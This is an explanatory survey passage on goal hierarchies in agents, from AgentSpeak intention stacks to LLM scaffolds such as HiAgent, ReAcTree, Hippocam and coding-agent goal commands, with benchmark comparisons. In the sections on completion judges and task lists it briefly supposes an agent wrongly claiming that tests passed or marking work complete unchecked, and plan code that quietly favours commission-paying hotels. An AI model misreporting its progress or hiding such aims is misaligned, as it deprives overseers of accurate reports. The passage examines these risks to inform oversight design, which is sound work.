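Each plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body. An exclamation mark indicates a goal to achieve. A plus sign before it means the agent has just received the goal, and a minus sign means an attempt at it has failed. The first line means that if the agent receives the goal of booking a hotel and believes the user is travelling, it can choose a hotel and then reserve a room. `reserve_room` has no exclamation mark because it is an action, which the agent can perform directly.

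Suppose the user asks for a hotel. The interpreter goes through these steps:

1. It takes an event from its queue, in this case the arrival of the goal `book_hotel`.
2. It finds every plan whose trigger matches the event. Only the first plan does.
3. It checks the context condition of each matching plan against the agent's beliefs. The agent believes that the user is travelling, so the plan is applicable.
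4. It selects one applicable plan. If there were several, it would still adopt only one.
5. It puts the plan on an intention. A request from outside starts a new intention, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that needs it.
6. It selects one of the agent's intentions and runs the next step of the plan on top.

In this case the next step is the subgoal `choose_hotel`. The interpreter adds it to the queue as a new event, and the intention waits until the interpreter finds a plan for the subgoal in a later cycle. An intention also waits while the agent carries out an action, because the action could still fail.

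An AgentSpeak intention is a stack of partly completed plans. The goal stack in the earlier hotel example held only goals, so after removing one, the model had to work out what to do next. Each entry in an AgentSpeak intention also contains the steps that remain. An agent can have several intentions at once, so a train booking would get its own stack.

### A failure and a recovery

The table shows the hotel intention from the user's request to the reservation. Each row shows the stack after the event in the first column, with the bottom plan on the left.

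| Event | Booking plan | Choosing plan | Address plan | Recovery plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a hotel | Next: choose a hotel | | | |
| The agent starts choosing a hotel | Waiting | Next: find the address | | |
| The agent starts looking for the address | Waiting | Waiting | Next: open the website | |
| The website does not load | Waiting | Waiting | Failed | Next: ask the organisers |
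| The organisers send the address | Waiting | Next: compare hotels | | |
| The agent settles on a hotel | Next: reserve a room | | | |

When the website fails to load, the interpreter creates the event `-!find_address`, which triggers the fourth plan. The interpreter puts this plan on top of the failed one, which stays on the stack so that programmers can examine it. The two plans below are unaffected. Without the fourth plan, Jason would have dropped the whole intention, including the hotel booking, because it treats a missing failure plan as an instruction not to try again.

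Bordini and Hübner ask programmers to write recovery plans because an agent's actions change the world. A program that searches for a logical proof can abandon one line of reasoning and try another without undoing anything, but an agent that has reserved a room in the wrong hotel may have to cancel the reservation before trying somewhere else.

Once the recovery plan finishes, the intention continues as if the agent had achieved the original subgoal (Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl, 2014, *Multiagent Systems*, lecture slides). So if `ask_for_address` counts as complete as soon as the email goes out, the agent will start comparing hotels without an address. The programmer can prevent this by making the action wait for a reply, or by adding a final step that tests whether the agent has a belief about the address.

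The context conditions have a similar limitation, because the interpreter checks them when it selects a plan and not while the plan is running. If the conference moves online after the first cycle, the agent will carry on booking even though `travelling(user)` is no longer true. A fifth plan can deal with this:

```
-travelling(user) : true <- .drop_intention(book_hotel).
```

When the agent stops believing that the user is travelling, this plan removes every intention that contains the goal of booking a hotel. Jason also has a command for treating a goal as achieved, which would be useful if the user supplied the address while the agent was still waiting for the website.

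### What the stack reveals

Bordini and Hübner define exactly what an AgentSpeak agent intends. Let $i[p]$ be an intention with plan $p$ on top of the stack $i$. The goals in it are:

$$
\text{agls}(i[p]) =
\begin{cases}
\{g\} \cup \text{agls}(i) & \text{if the trigger of } p \text{ is } +!g \\
\text{agls}(i) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The agent intends $g$ if $g$ is in any of its stacks, including those that are waiting. One failed attempt does not end an intention. After the website fails, the agent still intends to find the address because the failed plan remains on the stack.

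In AgentSpeak, a goal counts only as a desire, not an intention, until the interpreter adopts a plan for it, though the agent can leave the plan's details open. This is stricter than Bratman's theory, in which someone can intend to buy a book before deciding how to get to the shop.

The stack is a good guide to what the agent is doing because the interpreter can act only through it. The hotel agent opens the website because that is the next step of the plan on top of the stack, and if someone deleted the intention, the agent would stop. A language-model agent could keep a list of goals in a file and ignore it, but Jason cannot run a plan without using the stack. Rao and Georgeff chose separate data structures partly to help agents communicate with people, and partly because they expected such programs to be easier to build, maintain and verify. Formal rules also let people prove things about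 a program. For example, Bordini and Hübner note that if an agent drops a desire and checks for it in the next cycle, the check will fail.

The stack does not show everything about an agent's goals. The interpreter treats the name `compare_hotels` only as a label, so the code behind it could favour hotels that pay a commission without any sign of this on the stack. Some goals never appear on the stack at all. Georgeff and Lansky's robot had procedures that ran whenever it detected an obstacle. They describe avoiding obstacles and staying safe as goals implicit in these procedures, but nobody had entered either as a goal. Similarly, a change of belief triggers the plan that cancels the hotel booking, and this adds no goal to the agent's intentions.

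### The cost of writing plans

A programmer has to write the plan library. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, describes this work as "tedious and highly error-prone" and says it may be infeasible when the environment has many possible states. The hotel agent can cope with a broken website if the organisers answer their email. If they don't, it gives up the booking, even if their automatic reply includes a telephone number. A person would call the number, but the agent has no plan for calling because the programmer did not think to write one.

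Older expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, had the same weakness. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call these systems a "glass box" because developers could trace their reasoning step by step. But the systems failed on questions their rules did not cover, and adding rules by hand was too slow to fix this.

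Rao and Georgeff had a better experience with plan libraries. Programmers could add a plan for a special case without changing the existing ones. When plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulator, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months. However, people still had to foresee each situation.

Léveillé's tool generates the plans automatically. It takes a formal model of the environment and computes what the agents should do for every combination of facts they might be unsure about. In a small grid game, the resulting plans enabled two agents to find a treasure and mine it together. But someone has to write the model, including the possible states and the effects of every action. This is manageable for a twelve-square grid but much harder for the websites and people involved in booking a hotel.

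### Adding a language model

A language model can suggest what to do in situations no programmer foresaw, which makes it an obvious addition to a BDI program. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that combine such programs with machine learning, 50 of which used language models. In 81 papers, machine learning helped to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. Only seven dealt with revising beliefs, and most of those did not address how to resolve conflicts between beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini think researchers avoid steps like belief revision because they require reliable checks, which are hard to carry out on a neural network.

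The survey behind these figures includes agents whose designers never mention beliefs or intentions, as long as the agents' parts correspond roughly to the BDI model. Agiollo and Omicini share other researchers' concern that developers are discarding concepts such as intention because language models seem to work without them. They argue that engineers still need these concepts to design agents properly.

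The hybrids differ in how much of the agent's work the language model does. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) describes the model in ChatBDI, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, as a conversational interface between people and BDI agents. The BDI agents still choose plans and manage their intentions.

NatBDI, by Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, uses a model in the agent's reasoning. Agiollo and Omicini describe a conversational agent in which a neural network turns people's requests into beliefs for the BDI program to use. Collier and colleagues give the model a larger role, describing the whole reasoning cycle as based on a language model. In either design, an error by the model could lead the interpreter to adopt the wrong plan, even if the interpreter followed its own rules perfectly.

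Collier and colleagues' own system, astra-langchain4j, is a library for ASTRA, another language in the AgentSpeak family. A programmer still writes the plans, but a plan step can send a question to a language model. The library can turn the agent's beliefs into sentences and add them to the question. The model answers the question, and the interpreter does everything else, including selecting the plan that asks it and running the steps that use the answer.

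The first of three examples is a travel planner. One agent sends a request for a three-day trip to Nepal to four others in a fixed order, and each uses a language model to add its advice. This demonstrates that the parts work together but doesn't assess the itineraries.

In the second example, the model chooses moves in noughts and crosses, while ordinary plans manage the turns. GPT-4o-mini consistently lost to a program that always took the first free square, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better. Asking the model to review its own moves didn't help, and it sometimes rejected every available move. A version that first asked whether the player was in danger of losing won consistently for a while, then began losing again when the researchers ran the same code on another day. These were informal trials of two small models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. But the model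 sometimes picked squares that were already full. The agent's beliefs included the board, so a simple check in the plan could have caught this mistake whatever the model's ability.

The third example gives the model more control. The model receives the positions of some blocks and returns a complete list of moves for building a tower. The interpreter carries out the moves one at a time, waiting after each one until the agent's beliefs show that the block has moved. This worked for a tower of blocks a, b and c. For a tower of b, a and d, the model returned much the same moves, and the attempt failed. Someone reading the agent's intentions could see which tower it was building and which block it was moving, but not why the model had chosen that order.

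Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that a model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but that the surrounding program should use explicit rules to decide whether to adopt them. He imagines an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When one overheats, the model suggests a cause and proposes limiting the vehicle's power. Ordinary code checks that the agent has permission and runs a simulation before allowing a reversible limit. Nowaczyk did not build or test this system.

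The hotel agent could work in the same way. If the organisers never answered, the model could draft a plan to telephone them, and the interpreter could accept it if making calls was among the agent's permitted actions. This check would not establish whether calling was a sensible way to get the address. The new plan would go on the stack like any other, where people could read it.

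## How do language-model agents build and update a goal hierarchy?

A BDI interpreter follows fixed rules for adding goals to the stack and removing them. In most language-model agents, a language model instead decides what to aim for next and whether the agent has achieved its last aim, and the scaffold stores these decisions. The designs differ in which model writes the goals, what causes a change, what happens to a goal after the agent finishes with it, and how much the acting model, the one that chooses the agent's actions, can read.

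### One subgoal or a whole plan

The simplest arrangement is for the acting model to write one goal at a time. In HiAgent, Hu and colleagues prompt the model to write a subgoal before it does anything. At each later step, the model either chooses another action for that subgoal or, if it thinks it has achieved the subgoal, writes a new one. The change triggers a summary. A language model reads all the actions and observations that belong to the old subgoal and writes a single line about what happened and whether the agent met the subgoal. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 both acted and wrote the summaries. The scaffold then hides the original text and puts the summary in its place, so the model's working memory looks like this:

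$$m_t = (g_0, s_0, \ldots, g_{n-1}, s_{n-1}, g_n, a_{n0}, o_{n1}, \ldots)$$

Here $g_0$ to $g_{n-1}$ are the past subgoals and $s_0$ to $s_{n-1}$ are their summaries. The agent gets full actions and observations only for the current subgoal, $g_n$. For example, an agent looking for a hotel that has moved on to comparing rooms would have in its context the past subgoal "find the venue's address", a one-line summary giving the address, and every hotel page it has opened since.

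The acting model decides when a subgoal is finished and moves on, but the summary contains a second judgement, which may differ. If the agent mistakes the organisers' office for the conference venue, for example, the summary might record that the agent has not found the venue's address, and the model can take this into account when it writes later subgoals. If the one-line summary doesn't explain what went wrong, the model can call a retrieval function, and the scaffold restores that subgoal's full history.

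HiAgent's subgoals form a sequence rather than a stack, because the agent cannot suspend one subgoal while it works on another. For example, if the conference website fails to load and the agent decides to look for the organisers' invitation instead, it must either treat that search as part of the same subgoal or replace the subgoal.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Agents via Global Planning and Hierarchical Execution* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes GoalAct, a system in which the model writes a plan for the whole task and rewrites it before every step. Each step in the plan has a description and a broad skill, such as searching, coding or writing, and the last step is always to finish. The model chooses a particular tool only when it reaches the step. Chen and colleagues use broad skills because earlier planning agents often wrote steps that they could not carry out.

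In one GoalAct example, a user asks how many cases a law firm handled in 2021 but identifies the firm only through a chain of clues. It is the newest firm in the area where a certain company has its registered address, and that company was the defendant in the most valuable case involving another firm, Anhui Ankang. GoalAct first writes code to fetch Anhui Ankang's cases and sort them by value. Once it has the case number, it updates the plan to search for the defendant next, which is a mining company. Code suits the first step because the agent has to sort many records, while the second step needs only a simple search.

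The rule for updating the plan is:

$$G_t = \pi(Q \mid T \mid S_t)$$

$G_t$ is the new plan, $Q$ is the user's question, $T$ is the set of tools, and $S_t$ is the record of the steps the agent has carried out and what it observed. A finished step stays in that record along with its result. Planned steps that the agent has not yet carried out can be lost, because the previous plan is not one of the inputs. If the old plan included checking the cancellation terms before reserving a room, the agent could omit that step from the new plan, and the rule would not require it to justify the change. GoalAct's plan shows the model the whole task at every step, but it has little of the stability that Bratman expects of an intention.

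### Trees of advice and trees of agents

Some goals have no obvious first step. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SelfGoal*, wanted agents to pursue broad aims such as making the most profit in an auction. Their system grows a tree of subgoals while the agent is playing. It starts by breaking the main goal into subgoals in light of the agent's first action, and then repeats four steps:

1. The scaffold shows a language model the current situation and the subgoals at the ends of the branches. The model picks the few that seem most useful.
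2. The scaffold adds these to the acting model's prompt, and the acting model chooses an action. The prompt allows it to follow only some of the advice.
3. The language model breaks the chosen subgoals into finer ones, using what has just happened.
4. The scaffold compares the wording of each new subgoal with those already in the tree, and adds it only if it is different enough.

The tree stops growing after several rounds without additions. The scaffold can then delete any subgoal that the model has ignored for more than five rounds in a row.

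SelfGoal never marks a subgoal as finished. For example, "Watch for bargains" has no exit condition, and the agent can use it when money is short and ignore it otherwise. A subgoal drops out of the prompt when the model stops choosing it, which can happen whether or not the agent has achieved it. The tree is therefore more a collection of advice than a record of progress. It shows what the agent might consider, and the latest selection shows which advice was in the prompt, but neither shows how far the agent has got.

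The trees can also repeat a goal beneath itself. Yang and colleagues print one from a game in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. In it, "Identify Trustworthy Players" has the subgoal "Consider Long-Term Behavior", which in turn has the subgoal "Identify Trustworthy Players". Asking Anscombe's question "Why?" about the lowest goal therefore leads back to the same goal. The similarity filter should reduce such repetition, but it compares wording and doesn't check whether a subgoal is a means to the goal above it.

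Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, use a tree in which each goal has an agent of its own. The first agent receives the user's request. Like any other language-model agent, it can act or write out its reasoning, but it can also expand the tree. To do this, it writes a list of subgoals and chooses how to combine them. The scaffold creates an agent for each subgoal, and the parent waits for the result. These new agents can expand the tree further. There are three ways to combine subgoals:

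- **Sequence:** The agents run in order, and all of them have to succeed. If one fails, the sequence fails immediately. A hotel agent could use this for choosing a hotel and then reserving a room.
- **Fallback:** The agents run in order until one succeeds. This would suit looking for the address on the website and, if that fails, asking the organisers.
- **Parallel:** Every agent runs, even if an earlier one fails, and a majority vote decides the overall result. Despite the name, they run one after another.

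The first two correspond to the AND-steps and OR-steps in Tarau's earlier program. The majority vote is riskier. If an agent arranging a trip uses a parallel node and books a train ticket and a restaurant table but no hotel, the node reports success because two of the three subgoals succeeded. Choi and colleagues intended parallel nodes for independent subgoals, such as putting several objects in different places. A designer could use a stricter rule when every subgoal matters.

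An agent in the tree finishes when it declares success, gives up or runs out of permitted decisions, which counts as a failure. The node above it combines the results of its agents and passes the overall outcome to their parent. Each agent's context contains only its own subgoal and observations, so a long search for juice doesn't clutter the context of the agent looking for pudding. But agents sometimes need what others have learned, so for household tasks Choi and colleagues add a shared record of where movable objects are. When an agent opens a fridge and sees juice, the scaffold stores the location for other agents to look up. A hotel agent would need a similar record of the venue's address, or the agent choosing the hotel might have to search for it again.

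The scaffold also has a longer-term memory that outlasts each task's tree of subgoals. After a successful task, it stores the full history of each agent that took part, including agents that failed at their own subgoals. When a new agent starts, the scaffold finds past subgoals with similar wording and adds their histories to the prompt as examples.

### Giving the stack to a separate model

In most of these systems, a single model writes the goals and chooses the actions, but a designer can also split these jobs between a planner and an actor. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents of this kind. The planner writes a subgoal, and the actor tries to carry it out. When the actor finishes or runs into difficulty, it reports back, and the planner writes a new subgoal.

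When one model plans and another acts, they can disagree about the state of the task. In a puzzle about pushing boxes, the planner set a reasonable subgoal, but the actor's estimate of a box's position was one column too far to the right. The actor pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle impossible to solve. Li and colleagues found such disagreements in 85% of the failed attempts they analysed. To address this, they have both models fill in the same short form about the scene. If the answers conflict, the scaffold pauses the game and shows both models the disputed entries to discuss. The scaffold doesn't determine which answer is correct, so the models could still agree on a mistake.

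Zeng and colleagues divide the work differently in Hippocam, the agent whose prompt supplied the rules for the hotel stack. Its main agent performs the task, while a separate model called Janus only maintains the stack. In the paper's experiments, both use models from the same family.

They call each goal on the stack an intent and define it as:

$$i = \langle p, \chi, b \rangle$$

Here $p$ is the purpose, $\chi$ is the exit conditions, and $b$ is the number of the first message that belongs to the intent. Every message from $b$ up to the latest one serves that purpose. The scaffold uses $b$ to identify which text it can compress when the intent closes. The starting number also helps to explain why Zeng and colleagues chose a stack over a tree. A conversation is a single line of messages, and nested intents divide it into stretches that fit inside one another.

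Janus runs before every call to the main agent, so each step needs at least two model calls. It reads the conversation and the current stack and decides whether to open or close any intents. Zeng and colleagues group the possible results into four operations:

- **Continue** leaves the stack unchanged.
- **Deepen** adds one or more narrower intents on top.
- **Close** removes finished intents from the top and adds nothing.
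- **Shift** removes finished intents and adds new ones for the next part of the work.

The prompt is meant to stop Janus from closing intents too early. Promising to do something is not enough to close an intent, nor is checking a sample when the exit condition covers the whole set. If a search result contains the answer but the main agent has not yet analysed it, the intent stays open. To avoid planning too far ahead, Janus must open only the levels it can already see a need for. Its first intent must preserve the details of the user's request. The scaffold rejects impossible changes, such as closing an intent while a narrower one above it is still open.

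When intents open or close, Janus adds a message to the main agent's context stating which purposes have ended, what to pursue next, and when that work will count as a success or failure. The message is in the first person, so the main agent reads a goal written by another model as if it were its own thought.

The stack controls the agent's behaviour less tightly in Hippocam than in AgentSpeak, whose interpreter can act only through its stack. Hippocam's stack affects the main agent through Janus's guidance and by determining which earlier messages the agent can still read in full. The agent could read guidance about hotels and look for restaurants anyway.

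### Janus and the hotel booking

Zeng and colleagues do not use a hotel example, but their rules are specific enough to apply to one. The earlier exit condition for finding the address was met if the organisers' website gave one. Janus can open and close intents but cannot edit an open one, so an address from another source would not quite fit. The condition used here therefore accepts an address from any reliable source. The table shows how the booking could go.

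| What has just happened | Operation | Open intents, broadest first |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a hotel | Deepen | Book a hotel → choose a hotel → find the venue's address |
| The conference website fails to load | Deepen | Book a hotel → choose a hotel → find the venue's address → find the organisers' invitation |
| The agent opens the invitation and its text appears | Continue | No change |
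| The agent notes the address and searches for hotels near it | Close | Book a hotel → choose a hotel |
| The agent settles on a hotel and opens its booking page | Shift | Book a hotel → reserve a room |
| The hotel's website shows a confirmation | Continue | No change |
| The agent notes that the confirmation covers all three nights and adds the stay to the user's calendar | Close | None |

Janus opens three intents at the start because the request already requires all three. The bottom one has to include the dates, the price limit and the walking distance, since "arrange accommodation" would lose them. Janus doesn't yet open an intent for reserving a room, because the agent may not find a suitable hotel. An AgentSpeak program would already have this step in its booking plan, but Janus has to work out the next step each time.

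If the website fails and the agent only reloads the page, Janus should continue. Here the agent searches the user's email for the invitation, so Janus deepens, because the search is a separate task that could itself succeed or fail.

The next two rows show that the stack can lag behind the work. The invitation contains the address, but Janus at first treats it as unread text. The main agent then notes the address and, in the same reply, starts searching for hotels. Janus gets its next turn only after the search results arrive. Until then, the stack still shows the agent looking for an invitation.

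Once the agent has picked a hotel, Janus closes "choose a hotel" and opens "reserve a room" at the same level. Before a shift like this, it has to check that the new work isn't part of the work it is closing. For instance, comparing prices is part of choosing a hotel, so Janus should not treat it as a successor. In the last row, Janus closes both remaining intents even though the agent still has to tell the user about the booking. It is instructed to treat an intent as complete if only the final answer is left.

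### What remains of a closed intent

After Janus closes an intent, the main agent writes one more reply with the old messages still in its context. A third model then condenses these messages into a memory, and the scaffold replaces the messages with that memory. After a search for the venue's address, the memory might be: "The conference website would not load. The organisers' invitation in the user's email gives the venue as 14 Harbour Street." The third model has instructions to keep changes the agent has made, conclusions it has reached, the evidence for them, and failures it learned from.

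HiAgent also summarises finished work, but Hippocam gives the summarising model the whole chain of intents. The chain shows that the agent was looking for the address in order to choose a hotel, so the summary should keep the street address and omit the conference dinner menu. Because the stack lags behind the agent's work, the first hotel search happened before Janus closed the address intent, and its results are among the messages that the scaffold is about to replace. The instructions therefore require the model to preserve anything the agent has found but not yet used, if a broader intent will need it.

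Zeng and colleagues illustrate why it helps to give a summarising model the agent's purpose. In their example, an agent reads a long restaurant menu and later has to order from it. When the summarising model was given the agent's role as a customer, it kept the individual dishes. Without the intents to guide it, it kept mainly category names and item-number ranges, and the agent ordered something that wasn't on the menu. This is a single case, and they do not treat it as proof that the missing guidance caused the mistake.

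The scaffold never deletes the original messages. It stores them under the memory that replaced them, and the main agent can retrieve them with a recall tool. For example, if the user asks about a conference dinner, the agent can recall the invitation. Each call opens only one layer of compression, so the agent may need several calls to recover original text that the scaffold has compressed more than once.

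As the conversation grows, a fourth model repeatedly combines and compresses older memories, separating what the agent did from what it learned. The account of what the agent did becomes vaguer each time, while facts are supposed to keep their details. By default, compression starts when an older stretch contains at least two memories of closed intents and about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It also starts whenever the context is likely to exceed 80% of its limit.

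This compression does not affect the messages Janus used to open the intents still on the stack. But the user's request comes before the stack, so the scaffold may eventually compress it. Janus therefore has a practical reason to copy the user's details into the first intent. If the exit condition includes the 180-euro limit, the agent can still read that limit after the scaffold has summarized the original request.

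### Codex Goals

Companies that sell coding agents have also given them explicit goals, although the agents' goal records are simpler than Hippocam's. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) reported on 30 April that OpenAI had added a goal command to Codex, its coding agent. The feature left its experimental stage on 21 May, according to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026).

In OpenAI's Codex, a user might type `/goal` followed by an instruction to bring a checkout page's loading time below 120 milliseconds without breaking any tests. Codex normally works on a request, reports back and waits. With a goal, it can check whether it has reached the target and start another round of work by itself. OpenAI stores the goal only in the current thread, meaning one continuing conversation with its files and commands. The record contains the objective, its status, a budget and a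 count of what the agent has used.

Codex continues automatically only if the goal is active and within budget, the previous turn has ended, and no user message is waiting. If Codex uses no tools during an automatic turn, the scaffold stops it from starting another, since it may be generating text without making progress. When the budget runs out, Codex is supposed to stop working, summarise its progress and suggest a next step. The goal then has the status "budget-limited" rather than "complete".

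OpenAI advises users to write goals with a clear exit condition, which "improve performance" lacks. Users should specify the result they want, how Codex can verify it, and what it must not damage. They can also limit which files it may use, explain how it should choose its next attempt, and tell it when to give up. Suppose the goal is to cut checkout loading time from 180 to below 120 milliseconds without breaking any tests. Codex should continue if it reaches only 135 milliseconds, or if it gets below 120 but breaks a test. If it can't run the speed test, it should report the problem.

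Sometimes a user can't tell in advance how much of a task is possible. OpenAI gives the example of reproducing a paper about using neural networks to manage financial risk. The paper did not include the random seeds, training data or saved models needed to repeat its experiments exactly. OpenAI set the goal of producing the best reproduction the available material allowed, with a final report that distinguished confirmed results from approximate and blocked ones. Codex could honestly complete this goal without matching every number.

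The scaffold limits how the model can change the goal. According to OpenAI's guide, the model can start a goal and mark one complete. Codex later added a "blocked" status for work that cannot proceed. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese analysis of its source code, shows that the model can set this status too. The table combines the guide with these later rules.

| Change to the goal | Who can make it |
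|---|---|
| Start a goal | The user, or the model if the user or system has explicitly asked for one |
| Mark it complete | The model, after checking the evidence |
| Mark it blocked | The model, if the same obstacle persists for at least three goal turns in a row |
| Pause, resume or clear it | The user or the system |
| Stop it for reaching its budget | The user or the system |

The rule about three turns appears in a copy of the tool's instructions on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The rule should stop the model from giving up at the first difficulty. The instructions also tell the model not to turn ordinary requests into goals. If a thread already has a goal, the model can't create another, and the tool for updating a goal changes only its status. The model therefore can't use these tools to replace a difficult objective with an easier one.

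Codex Goals are explicit, but they do not form a hierarchy. The record stores only the overall goal, like the bottom entry of the hotel stack. If Codex decides that it must fix a database query before it can speed up the checkout page, it doesn't add this subgoal to the record. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends telling Codex to work in checkpoints and keep a short progress log, which would give a reader some idea of the subgoals. But this depends on the user asking for it, and the scaffold doesn't use the log to decide whether the agent may continue.

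### Who decides that a goal is complete?

STRIPS used a theorem prover to check whether it had reached a goal, whereas Codex relies on the same model that did the work. When Codex continues, the scaffold adds a prompt in which OpenAI requires the model to audit the work by comparing the objective with test results, changed files or other concrete evidence. The prompt specifies that believing the work is probably finished isn't enough. A test result is good evidence, but the model still has to run the right test and interpret the result correctly.

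Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a goal command that uses a second model to judge whether an exit condition has been met. After each turn, the scaffold sends the condition and the conversation to this small, fast model, which returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a brief reason. According to Anthropic, if the verdict is "not yet met", Claude continues working with the reason as guidance. If the verdict is "met" or "impossible", the scaffold clears the goal and records the outcome in the transcript. If Claude keeps replying for several turns without using a tool, the scaffold stops the loop but leaves the goal in place.

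The two verdicts that end a goal closely match the two beliefs that force Cohen and Levesque's agent to drop a persistent goal, but the verdicts come from a model that did none of the work. Codex's "blocked" status is weaker than "impossible", because an obstacle might go away. If the reason for a goal disappears, it is up to the user or the system to drop it, because the model in Codex has no status that means "no longer worth doing". For example, if the company decides to close its online shop, the user can clear the goal.

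A separate judge isn't evaluating its own work, but it can judge only what it reads. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a similar feature, inspired by Codex, in an agent called Hermes. Its judge checks whether the agent's last response satisfies the goal. If that response wrongly claims that all the tests passed, the judge may have no evidence to check the claim against. Claude Code's judge receives the whole conversation, so it is more likely to find a failed test from an earlier turn. Hippocam's Janus also reads the conversation, but it judges every intent on the stack, not just the user's overall goal.

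### Claude Code's task list

Claude Code has a separate set of tools that the acting model uses to write and update a task list. The model adds an item as "pending", changes it to "in progress" when it starts the work, and marks it "completed" when it succeeds. It can also delete items it no longer needs. Anthropic expects the model to make a list for most jobs with at least three distinct actions, or when the user provides several tasks. The model can read the list back, and each change also appears in the program's output, where another application can use it to show progress.

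These tools give the model more freedom than Codex Goals do. The model can add, complete or delete items without asking the user. The documented life cycle has no separate check by a judge, so "completed" may mean only that the model marked the item that way.

Since version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, Anthropic has provided the list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says newer models can keep track of multi-step work without writing a list. The documentation includes no experiment to support this practical judgement, but Anthropic can observe how its own models behave.

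Developers can still turn the tools on for newer models, but Anthropic recommends this only if their application reads the updates to keep a log or display progress. The list's main purpose has therefore changed from helping the model organise its work to helping people and other programs follow it. Without the list, the subgoals may still appear briefly in the model's reasoning, or they may exist only in the network's internal activity. An observer can still see Claude's commands and edits, but has to work out which part of the job each one serves.

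## Do explicit goals make agents more successful?

The most direct test of explicit goals is to run the same agent with and without them on the same tasks, but few researchers have done exactly that. Most have compared a plainer agent with a complete design, which usually adds memory, tools or extra model calls as well as goals. HiAgent, SelfGoal, GoalAct and ReAcTree all beat their baselines when their designers tested them. In experiments that test the parts of these designs separately, the goals account for only part of the improvement. When other researchers reran HiAgent on a newer model in October 2026, it did better than a plain agent on one test, worse on another and the same on a third.

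### The designers' own results

The usual baseline is ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought before each action but keeps no separate record of its goals. The table gives one result from each design's own paper.

| Design | Test | Model | Baseline result | Result with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiAgent (2024) | Five kinds of simulated task | GPT-4 Turbo | 21% (plain agent) | 42% |
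| SelfGoal (2024) | Auctions against three other agents | GPT-4 Turbo | Rating of 36.5 (ReAct) | Rating of 39.0 |
| GoalAct (2025) | 300 legal tasks | GLM-4-Plus | 75.0% (ReAct) | 87.1% |
| ReAcTree (2026) | 100 household tasks | Qwen 2.5 72B | 31% (ReAct) | 61% |

The HiAgent and SelfGoal results are dated, since much stronger models have replaced the ones they used. Hu and colleagues allowed each agent 30 steps. HiAgent's advantage varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at changing a car tyre, compared with 10% for the plain agent, but both succeeded in 50% of attempts at moving objects between rooms. The plain agent performed badly with a long history. After 20 steps of a block-stacking task, fewer than 10% of its chosen actions were possible, while HiAgent's share stayed above 80%.

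Yang and colleagues tested SelfGoal with seven models in four games, against ReAct and three other designs. SelfGoal had the best score in 26 of the 28 pairings of model and game, though sometimes by very little. In the auction game with GPT-4, it scored 39.02, compared with 38.98 for a design that learns lessons from past attempts.

The scoring of two of these games also makes the results hard to interpret. In one, five players decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. Each player gets back only 40% of what they put in, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. Yang and colleagues count lower contributions as better, and with GPT-4 the contribution score fell from 19.55 under ReAct to 11.95 under SelfGoal. But a group that contributes nothing ends up with fewer tokens in total than one that contributes everything. In the bargaining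 game, the score is the gap between the two sides' profits, so a failed negotiation that leaves both sides with nothing would get a perfect score. SelfGoal's advice clearly changed how the agents played, but a better score doesn't always mean that they ended up with more.

The success rate that Chen and colleagues report for GoalAct is also unusual, because it is the average share of required keywords that appear in the agent's answers. An answer with three of four keywords scores 75%, even if the missing keyword is the name the user asked for.

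ReAcTree was tested more strictly, because a household task counted as a success only if the agent achieved the whole goal. Choi and colleagues also gave ReAct the same shared record of object locations and the same amount of space for examples from past tasks. ReAcTree still did better with all seven models, by 6 to 30 percentage points. In a second set of household tasks, which are shorter and take place in one room, the gain was smaller, at 4.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B in unfamiliar rooms. When one of these tasks called for a cooked slice of potato in the fridge, ReAct sliced the potato and put it in the fridge without cooking it. ReAcTree split the request into four subgoals, including cooking the slice, so it used the microwave first.

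### Which part of the design helps?

HiAgent has the model write subgoals and hides the details of finished work. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues also tested an agent that wrote subgoals but kept its whole history in the context. On the tyre task, the plain agent succeeded 10% of the time, the agent with subgoals alone 40%, and the full HiAgent 60%. This is good evidence that writing subgoals helped GPT-4 Turbo, because the two weaker agents differed in little else. But it comes from one kind of task, and the test may have had only ten problems, since every success rate is a multiple of 10%. In that case, the gap between 40% and 60% would be two problems.

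Hiding old text helped only when a good summary replaced it. Hu and colleagues also tried keeping only the last observation from each finished subgoal. That version succeeded 30% of the time, less often than the version that kept everything.

For GoalAct, the ability to write code mattered more than the plan. Its score with GLM-4-Plus fell from 87.1% to 79.0% when Chen and colleagues removed the plan of the whole task, and to 73.0% when they removed the coding skill. The plan also didn't help most on the longest tasks, as it should if it works by keeping the agent on course. Removing it cut the score from 91.9% to 73.8% on questions that require two linked steps, but only from 69.8% to 69.5% on questions that require five. There were only 20 of these five-step questions, so the result is weak evidence.

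Some agents with plans did much worse than agents without them. Chen and colleagues tested one agent that wrote a complete plan and followed it to the end, and another that could revise its plan after each step. With GLM-4-Plus, the two agents scored 54.1% and 53.6%, while ReAct, which thinks one step ahead, scored 75.0%. They partly attribute the low scores to planned steps that the agent couldn't carry out, a problem GoalAct's broad skills are meant to avoid.

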